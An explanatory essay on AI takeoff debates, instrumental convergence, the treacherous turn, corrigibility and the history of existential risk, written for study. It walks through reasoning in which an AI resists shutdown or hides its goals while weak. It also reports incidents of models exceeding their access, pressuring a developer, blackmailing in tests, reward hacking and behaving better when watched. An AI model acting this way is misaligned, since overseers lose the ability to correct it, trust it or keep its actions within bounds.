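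Hanson wanted a theory to work on familiar cases before anyone applied it to an unfamiliar one. An example of a small team that got far ahead of the world by improving its own tools would have helped Yudkowsky's case, but Hanson could not recall one. A convincing reason why one AI's discoveries would not spread to others would also have helped. Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the designer matter most, human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. Yudkowsky replied that many theories fit the same history. With only three jumps as evidence, that objection also applies to Hanson's theory.

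### How long a lead has to be

The disputed outcome is what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, as Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the relevant chapter. Whoever held it could form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency able to solve all major global coordination problems. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. His moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Grace reports in *Superintelligence 6* that Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slower one. She does not think his argument holds.

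Whether one project pulls far ahead of all others depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead over its nearest rival. Bostrom's historical examples, which include nuclear weapons and space rockets, suggest leads of a few months to a few years.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival and a takeoff multiplies a system's capability by about a thousand, or ten doublings. If the takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before its rival begins, and for those five months it is a thousand times as capable. If the takeoff lasts five years and the doublings are evenly spaced, each takes six months, so the leader stays only twice as capable as its rival.

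The five-year case is less reassuring if progress accelerates. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the first takes about eighteen and a half months and the last about three weeks. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind still has more than four doublings to go, so the leader is about eighteen times as capable as the rival. Grace notes that Bostrom made this point more generally, saying that a second project can be well into its takeoff and still be far inferior when the first one finishes.

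These calculations assume that the rival copies nothing and that the leader does not interfere with the rival. *The polarity problem draft*, which examines how likely one AI system is to end up in control, starts from a similar comparison between speed and lag. It adds that the leader must use its power to hold the others back before they can defend themselves.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the size of the project mattered too. In a contribution to Grace's post, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold gain would make it equivalent to a trillion-dollar team, which he said was still smaller than the world's militaries. One reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce everybody, because it could steal or concentrate on defeating armies. Christiano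 thought a firm that grew so rich was more likely to have its own assets seized, unless its abilities jumped so fast that nobody was ready.

Readers of the same post disagreed about the historical precedents. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Europeans, but they had many local allies, which an AI might also find, and their diseases killed huge numbers of people. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. One reader thought it could have used them to dominate the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry. So the monopoly may not have been decisive, even though it belonged to a government with a large share of the world's resources rather than to a small team.

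### Does the danger require a sudden leap?

Christiano argued for a slower takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano's argument does not depend on uploads. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build, so it comes first. If an incredibly intelligent AI would transform the world, a slightly less intelligent one would transform it nearly as much. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed.

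Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year for four years, compared with about 3% now. AI Impacts compared this pattern with estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found few exceptions. However, estimates for the distant past are little more than guesses, and none of that growth came from machines that could do research.

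Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay point by point. On chimpanzees, Christiano had argued that evolution never selected them for science or engineering, so their uselessness at both is weak evidence about AI, which developers try to make useful at every stage. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still found a small change that gave ability in a vast number of fields at once, so such changes exist and AI developers might come across one.

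Yudkowsky accepted that powerful systems would have weaker predecessors, but thought the predecessors would have much less effect. The Go program AlphaGo added only a little to earlier techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait to act until it can hide everything. He also thought regulation would keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy, and he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

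These examples show that steady technical progress can have abrupt effects, but not that it usually does, and Christiano's claim was about what to expect by default. Yudkowsky was more persuasive about warnings. He predicted that if an early system learned to avoid actions its operators would notice and dislike, the operators would be pleased with how well it behaved. A slow takeoff gives people more chances to see a problem, but they may still fail to recognise it.

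By 2019 many people who worried about AI no longer based their case on a sudden leap in its abilities. Adamczewski traced the change that year in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He found that the leap had supported three parts of Bostrom's case. It explained how one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and why people could not solve the alignment problem, making an AI's goals match human ones, by trial and error. It also made a "treacherous turn" more likely, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If progress is gradual, some system will probably try to deceive people before it is good at deception, and they will catch it.

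In Christiano and Grace's account, alignment is still a problem, but no single system has to leap ahead and defeat the others. Companies and governments put more and more AI systems to work throughout the economy, and if those systems have the wrong goals, human values gradually lose influence over what happens. One reply to Adamczewski explains that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the second best, while this gradual scenario depends only on the gap between AIs and people. Yudkowsky's fallback argument in 2008 had also relied on the gap between AIs and people.

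According to the same reply, it would probably not be easy to correct the goals early, while the systems were still weak, because a slightly misaligned system could be useful enough that nobody wanted to give it up. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would be safer. These stories are plausible, but Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm would be existential. The other dangers he discussed, including misuse and war between great powers, don't require a leap either, but he thought they would rarely be existential.

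A gradual takeoff might still end with one actor in charge. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued this by analogy with historical cases. A lead of a given length is worth more when everything moves faster. At ten times today's pace, for example, a six-month lead contains five years of progress. But rivals can also copy faster, so the lead may shrink. Kokotajlo later called one of the essay's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

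In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems that do research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They argue that aligning superintelligence would not remove every danger, because new weapons, or a small group of people who use AI to seize power, could do lasting harm even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

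A sceptic might suspect that supporters kept the same conclusion and looked for new premises to justify it. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* considers several explanations for the shift and treats some of them as weak evidence against the importance of the field. That seems about right. The gradual arguments need their own support and cannot rely on the speed or certainty claimed in the story they replaced.

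### The leads so far

As of late 2026, no developer's public models were far ahead of all others. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, another Google model had been first on the same index. The best models that anyone could download were Chinese and were some months behind.

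Followers stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Hanson expected this kind of leak. Distillation is also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument about the apple, because the student model learns from the teacher's answers and does not need to read its internal concepts.

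Hanson was wrong about other things. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and today's models are much closer to that than to the hand-built stores of knowledge he favoured. But he also said an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know, and today's models do so by training on human writing. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could replace people in one demanding job without building something that could learn many others, and today's general-purpose models fit that prediction well. But developers have improved them a great deal through steady effort, which he said would count partly against him.

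The cost of computing makes Yudkowsky's picture of a little-noticed project overtaking the world less likely. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had made about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. But high costs also weaken Christiano's objection about size. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the quarter imply costs of about $70 billion a year, seventy times the budget in his example. By his arithmetic, such a company would need to become about 150 times as productive to outcompete the world, or somewhat more because the world economy has grown since 2014. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than the 10,000-fold increase in his example.

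Economic growth so far does not favor either side. World output has not doubled within four years, let alone one. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, to $17 billion a quarter, so AI well short of superintelligence is already valuable, as Christiano expected. But that revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that weaker AI would leave total output almost unchanged.

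Public rankings may also miss the leads that matter most. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Since both have them, the report does not suggest that one company is alone in front. But if companies keep their best systems for their own research, rivals never see the outputs and cannot distil the models, which has been one of the main ways followers have caught up.

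All of these leads come from a period in which people still did or directed much of the research. Grace observed that until a system drives most of its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed. Both Hanson and Yudkowsky would predict close competition at this stage. No developer has yet fully automated its research, and the two disagree about what happens when one does so while the next is still six months behind.

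## Why might a superintelligent machine endanger people?

Good's optimism depended on the machine being docile, but he did not argue that it would or wouldn't be. An intelligence explosion does not imply either outcome, so the claim that the machine would be dangerous needs a separate argument about its goals.

Between 2003 and 2014, philosophers and computer scientists developed most of the argument that a superintelligent machine might endanger people. It holds that a machine indifferent to people could be just as deadly as one that hated them or resented serving them, because people need scarce resources to survive and the machine might have other uses for those resources. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected such indifference and dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction.

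### The paperclip machine

The best-known example comes from Bostrom (2003). *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing its goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence could equally well have the goal of serving humanity, with no desire to revolt. He worried that designers might accidentally choose the wrong goal, or build a machine that served only them. A subtler mistake could produce a "false utopia", which looks desirable in advance but permanently lacks something that people need to flourish.

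Bostrom also argued that a superintelligent machine's first goal would tend to last, because the machine would judge any change by the goals it already had. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would reject a different goal because it would predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips. A good goal would last for the same reason. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, which he would refuse because he does not want people to die. Bostrom limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and noted that people often don't have one.

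### Why a chess robot might resist its off switch

In 2003 Bostrom had said little about what a machine would do on the way to its goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro took up that question in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that a machine with a harmless goal would still behave harmfully unless its designers took great care. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess well.

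He explained the reasoning in a conference talk that March, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. Better software would improve every future game, so it has a reason to improve itself. But a careless change might alter its goal, so it also has a reason to study itself closely and protect that goal. Omohundro said the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

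Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) defines these drives as tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. A designer could therefore try to contradict them, for example by making the robot averse to changing its own code. Omohundro doubted this would work, because an intelligent machine would try to get around the aversion, perhaps by building a second machine to make the changes.

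Omohundro claimed that his argument applied to any sufficiently powerful system, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. He based this partly on a theorem from economics, which says that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility or risk wasting resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to find and remove such flaws in themselves.

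*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim that an AI could end up with these drives. The strong claim, that an AI very likely would have them, depends on how closely real systems resemble his rational agent.

Many listeners rejected even the simple version of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that audience members stood up, red in the face, to argue with him, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

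### Two theses about goals

Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that a mind could in principle have more or less any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and those skills can be used to cure malaria or to count grains of sand.

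The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" is a larger qualification, because the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply that any particular combination is easy to build, or indicate how likely a harmful goal is. Bostrom did think that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be technically easier to give a machine than concern for human welfare.

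His instrumental convergence thesis concerns means that help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He discussed five and gave exceptions to each:

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | Where it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | A machine that still exists can keep working on its goal | Software with many copies need not protect any one of them |
| Keeping its final goal | A successor with another goal would not pursue this one | A visible change of goal may win other agents' trust |
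| Better reasoning and knowledge | It makes better decisions | Good advice may be available from others |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Almost any project can use them | Equally powerful rivals may already hold them |

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have no urge to file tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans. A machine could likewise seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

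He also weakened Omohundro's claim about rationality. An agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs has little reason to remove them all, especially if removing them takes effort. So a powerful machine need not become the perfectly consistent maximiser that the theorem describes.

### From a factory to a catastrophe

Suppose the owners of a factory put an AI system in charge and tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It buys better machinery, finds cheaper wire and raises output. It is already acquiring resources and improving its technology, as the convergence thesis predicts, and so far the owners are delighted with the results.

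Then the owners decide they have enough paperclips and plan to switch the system off in a year. The factory makes a million paperclips a year and could run for ten more years. If the system cooperates, it will make a million more. If it resists and wins, it will make ten million. If it resists and loses, the owners will switch it off at once and it will make none.

Resistance therefore produces more paperclips on average than cooperation if its chance of success is above 10%. At a 1% chance, resistance yields an average of 100,000, so the system does better by cooperating. At 50%, it yields five million. The system has the same goal in both cases, and whether it looks docile depends on how powerful it is.

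This is the step that depends on very high capability. To have a good chance of succeeding, the system must be able to outmanoeuvre its owners and anyone who helps them, perhaps including other AI systems. That takes far more than skill at making paperclips. Turning the whole Earth into factories would take even more capability, and probably a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that is better than people at some kinds of work but could not win such a conflict might misbehave badly without being able to end humanity.

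A system with that much power would endanger people even if they stopped resisting, because it could use the material in farms, cities and human bodies. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that a superintelligence might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. People would then be unlikely to survive unless the machine's goal gave it a reason to leave them some.

Bostrom argued that a machine might acquire unlimited resources even if it had a fixed target, such as making 32 paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had made exactly 32 and that they met the specification, so it could keep checking, and more resources would allow more checks.

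That argument works only if the machine loses nothing by checking, as Bostrom acknowledged. Suppose the chance of an undetected mistake starts at one in a thousand, and each check halves it. If the goal also includes a penalty for each check equal to a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the machine stops after nine checks, because the tenth would reduce the risk by less than one in a million. A small penalty for using resources therefore solves this version of the problem, provided the designers can define "using resources" in a way that covers everything they care about.

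It is also hard to design a machine that will let people use its off switch properly. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine that gives a numerical value to every outcome, including its own shutdown. If the value of shutdown is too low, the machine resists being shut down, and if it is too high, the machine tries to make people press the off switch. If the designers make the machine indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent. This work shows that choosing the right value for shutdown is not enough to make a system "corrigible", the term researchers use for a system that lets people correct it.

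### Writing down what people value

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", a line Scientific American later quoted. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that it is very hard to replace a bad goal, such as making paperclips, with a good one. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a commentary that goes through several of his examples.

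A superintelligent machine might satisfy the wording of its goal in a way its programmers did not intend, which Bostrom called "perverse instantiation". For example, its goal might be to make people smile. The programmers may imagine it telling jokes, but paralysing everyone's face into a smile would be more reliable. If they forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each rule blocks one bad solution, and the machine looks for the next best one.

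Yudkowsky went further and argued that a goal system must be almost exactly right. He wrote that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to Yudkowsky. He imagined aliens with nearly all human values but much less capacity for boredom, who might spend most of their computing power replaying one wonderful experience.

A phone number is an extreme case, since a single wrong digit ruins it. People with quite different values live together, and a slightly wrong instruction often gives a mostly right result. But people can live together partly because nobody can impose one set of values on everyone and because they can correct mistakes later. The analogy becomes more apt as a machine gains the power to impose its values and prevent people from correcting mistakes.

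Researchers looked for alternatives to a fixed list of rules. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI could learn human values by watching people, asking questions and even scanning brains. They did not want the AI to hold those values permanently, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. Yudkowsky had already proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the machine acts on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought faster. Burden and colleagues point out that this leaves open how much agreement is enough.

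The problem of literal meaning looks less serious now that chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Any of the leading ones can explain why someone who asks for smiles does not want facial paralysis. But Bostrom had already allowed, in a passage that the IEET commentary quotes, that a machine might understand perfectly well what its programmers meant. If its goal was to make people happy rather than to do what the programmers intended, it would care about their intentions only as a means to that goal. Designers would still have to get the machine to act on what it understands.

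### Behaving well until it no longer has to

The factory example also suggests why testing a machine before trusting it might fail. While the system has only a 1% chance of winning, it cooperates, so its owners learn nothing about what it would do with a 50% chance. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence in this way, which is the first half of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

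Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine has a dangerous goal, and gives it a test that a safe machine always passes. If a dangerous machine can always fake a pass, the chance stays at 50% after the machine passes. If a dangerous machine can fake a pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 17%. Tests therefore become less informative as machines get better at deception.

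Some dangerous machines would not wait to act. Suppose the factory system could make a million paperclips by cooperating and a trillion by winning. A one-in-a-million chance of winning would then be worth as much to it as cooperating. A machine that faced shutdown and expected no better chance later would have a reason to gamble early, and people would probably catch it. Deception is the better strategy only for a machine that can recognise when it is being tested, can plan far ahead and expects its chances to improve.

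The IEET commentary accepts that a treacherous turn is possible but objects that if good behaviour might always be an act, no amount of it can reassure anyone. The idea may still be true, but its supporters need some evidence besides behaviour that could count against it, such as a way to see what a system is trying to do.

### Would an intelligent machine see that its goal is foolish?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, so a machine could be superbly intelligent without judging its final goal by human standards. This is his reply to the common objection that anything as intelligent as the paperclip machine would realise that paperclips are pointless. He adds that even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

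The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this reply creates a problem for the case for existential risk, which they say uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which only finds ways to reach a given goal. If each premise is true only in its own sense of "intelligence", the argument is invalid.

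Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. Human general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, so the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Purely instrumental intelligence does not seem dangerous enough, because a program like AlphaGo plays superhuman Go but deals only with the board. To become a threat, it would have to recognize facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

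A machine that cares only about winning would need to know that it cannot win while it is off, because a good planner needs such facts about how the world works. But the idea that some things matter more than winning is a judgement, and the machine would have no reason to act on it, even if it knew that people believe it. People revise their goals partly because they have many and can judge one by the others, which a machine with a single goal could not do.

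So the argument can survive with one sense of intelligence, if that sense covers planning across the whole world. But Müller and Cannon are right that its supporters must also assume that such a planner would not reason its way to better goals. Bostrom showed at most that it might not. Moral reflection would not guarantee safety either, since Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that conclusion. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

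### Tools and trained networks

Another objection is that people could build superintelligent tools instead of agents. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in a 2012 review. Google Maps finds the best route and displays it but does nothing to make anyone follow it. A more powerful tool could likewise work out the best plan and leave the decision to a person.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post on a Utrecht University site, makes a related point about Omohundro's chess robot. A program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. A chess program searches only chess moves, and no chess move can stop someone from unplugging it. The best chess programs have been far stronger than any person for years, and they have never tried to stop anyone from switching them off. Skill alone therefore does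 not produce the drives. They also require a system that has a goal about the wider world, can predict how the world will respond to its actions, and can take actions other than chess moves.

Bostrom expected a general superintelligence to be capable of initiative and of making its own plans. Developers now build systems that come much closer to this, because customers want AI that completes tasks as well as advising on them. A pure tool would still be safer in one respect, since it would not carry out its own plan. But a person would have to understand the plan well enough to reject a bad one, and that becomes harder as plans exceed human understanding. The tool objection shows that a dangerous agent is avoidable in principle, but competing companies may still build one.

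The last objection is that modern AI has no written-down goal to maximise. Engineers adjust the billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well in training, and the resulting system need not have a high score as its goal. In *Superintelligence*, a review with the same title as Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated the dangers of reward-maximising machines as dangers of AI in general. He also thought they often discussed the possibility of disaster as though they had shown it to be likely. Burden and colleagues add that people have general intelligence without obviously maximising anything.

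This is a good objection to the paperclip machine as a forecast. A trained network probably has many loosely connected tendencies, including some that resemble human scruples, and may be no more single-minded than a person. But the objection also removes Bostrom's most convenient assumption, that designers can at least choose the goal and know what it is. If training shapes the goal indirectly, designers may get one they never specified and cannot easily identify.

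In November 2025, Anthropic published a paper on what a model may learn from "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. The experiment shows that a narrow fault in training can have broad effects, but it doesn't show that ordinary training usually has them.

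### What trained models have done

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds evidence from real websites and computer systems, describing cases in which Claude went further than it should have. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and reached data that a restriction was meant to protect. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

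More serious incidents occurred during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it pressed a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate of nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often such things happen in ordinary use.

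Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of a configuration error. These cases are harder to interpret because a model that believes a target is imaginary may not be willing to harm a real one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incidents as serious. A first, smaller search had missed one of the four.

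Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on its own poor security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault closely matches one part of the theory, because a system with an ordinary goal met an obstacle and used means its makers did not want, without having been given a hostile goal.

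None of this shows a lasting drive for power. Evidence of such a drive would be a model that pursued the same aim across unrelated tasks, gathered resources its current task did not need, or sacrificed the task to keep itself running. In an April 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise said it had seen a willingness to misbehave to complete tasks but did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals".

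Some case studies that Anthropic published in summer 2026 come closer. They include cases where models acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. Anthropic chose them to make abstract threats concrete, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Even behaviour that looks like self-preservation may have another cause. In earlier experiments with invented scenarios, Claude resorted to blackmail. Anthropic now believes that this behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If the models were imitating stories, better training should remove it. But it should return as models become better planners, whatever they have read, if they were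 reasoning that they could not finish their work once people shut them down. The reported removal is some evidence for imitation, but a model that had learned to recognise the test would also avoid blackmail during it.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test gives a misleading picture of how it behaves elsewhere, even if the model has no secret plan.

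The lack of a lasting drive is also weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. A model that has an hour to finish a coding task gains little by surviving until next year or acquiring a power station. The theory predicts more self-preservation and resource acquisition from systems with longer-term goals and more power, but there is the least evidence about those systems.

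Anthropic considers the present danger from its own models small. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that the models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) called the risk low. It argued that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affected their behaviour in every context. It listed several limitations of this argument, including that the models might recognise tests without anyone noticing.

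METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

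Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a limit that an intelligence explosion would remove. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

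## How did superintelligence come to be classed as an existential risk?

Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines might succeed humanity, and in 1993 Vinge named extinction as a possible result of Good's intelligence explosion. Neither had a common measure for comparing this danger with nuclear war or an asteroid impact. The people who laid the groundwork for such a measure were mostly worried about other dangers.

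### Extinction before AI

The idea that humanity could die out through natural causes is fairly recent. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, dates it mainly from the nineteenth century onwards, after the zoologist Georges Cuvier had shown that species can go extinct. For a long time, scientists could not agree on anything that might kill everyone, apart from the slow running down of the universe.

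In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", mainly by spreading radioactive particles. In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled another mechanism, nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail worldwide.

Sagan also counted the people who would never be born if humanity died out. He calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion more people could be born. The world then had almost five billion people, so future people would outnumber the living by about 100,000 to one. If every life counts equally, a war that killed everyone would be about 100,000 times as bad as one that killed nearly everyone but let the survivors rebuild.

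The best-known version of this thought is a comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Bostrom later borrowed. Parfit gave two reasons for thinking that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people. Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people might have had. Others would regret the end of science, art and moral progress, which had existed for only a few thousand years and might have barely begun. The second reason doesn't depend on counting unborn people. Parfit was writing about nuclear war, but Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* discusses how his work later helped to motivate the movement concerned with existential risk.

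The philosopher John Leslie included machines among the threats to human survival in his 1996 book *The End of the World*, which he summarised for a newspaper in *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996). Most of the dangers he named were environmental, military or biological. He thought that "grey goo", runaway self-copying machines too small to see, was probably two or three centuries away. He considered ordinary computers a nearer threat because they helped to control nuclear weapons and because essential information systems might break down. Some AI researchers also thought it might be good if computers replaced everybody. Leslie objected that computers might never be conscious, in which case their lives would not be worth living. Such a replacement would require neither an intelligence explosion nor a mistake about the machines' goals, because the people involved would want it to happen.

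From such dangers alone, Leslie guessed that the risk of extinction within five centuries was about 5%. He raised this to 40% because of the "doomsday argument", devised by the cosmologist Brandon Carter. By Leslie's count, about one in ten of all the humans born so far are alive today, and that share would change little if humanity died out soon. If humanity lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we do. On these figures, we would be 1,000 times as likely to find ourselves living now if extinction is near. Applied in full, that factor would raise 5% to 98%, so Leslie must have discounted the argument heavily. Bostrom later argued that it does not apply to our situation, which would leave only the original guess.

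### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* classified such dangers by their outcome, whatever the cause, using scope (how many people are affected) and intensity (how badly each person is affected). A "terminal" outcome either destroys its victims or cripples them too badly to ever live the kind of life they hope for.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
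| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The grid leaves out probability, which Bostrom treated as a third dimension. He then divided existential disasters into four classes, whose names come partly from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions use the word "posthuman", his term for a society of people greatly enhanced by technology.

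| Class | What happens | The part machines might play |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A superintelligence with badly chosen goals destroys humanity |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never become posthuman | None of the main examples involves one |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a small part of what would be desirable | A flawed superintelligence, or the few people who control it, impose their goals on everyone |
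| Whimper | A posthuman world slowly and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition among fast-copying minds favours those that do nothing except work |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, though he offered the order only as a starting point for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we may be living in. Engineered viruses came just below superintelligence, and asteroids well below. His example of badly programmed superintelligence was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

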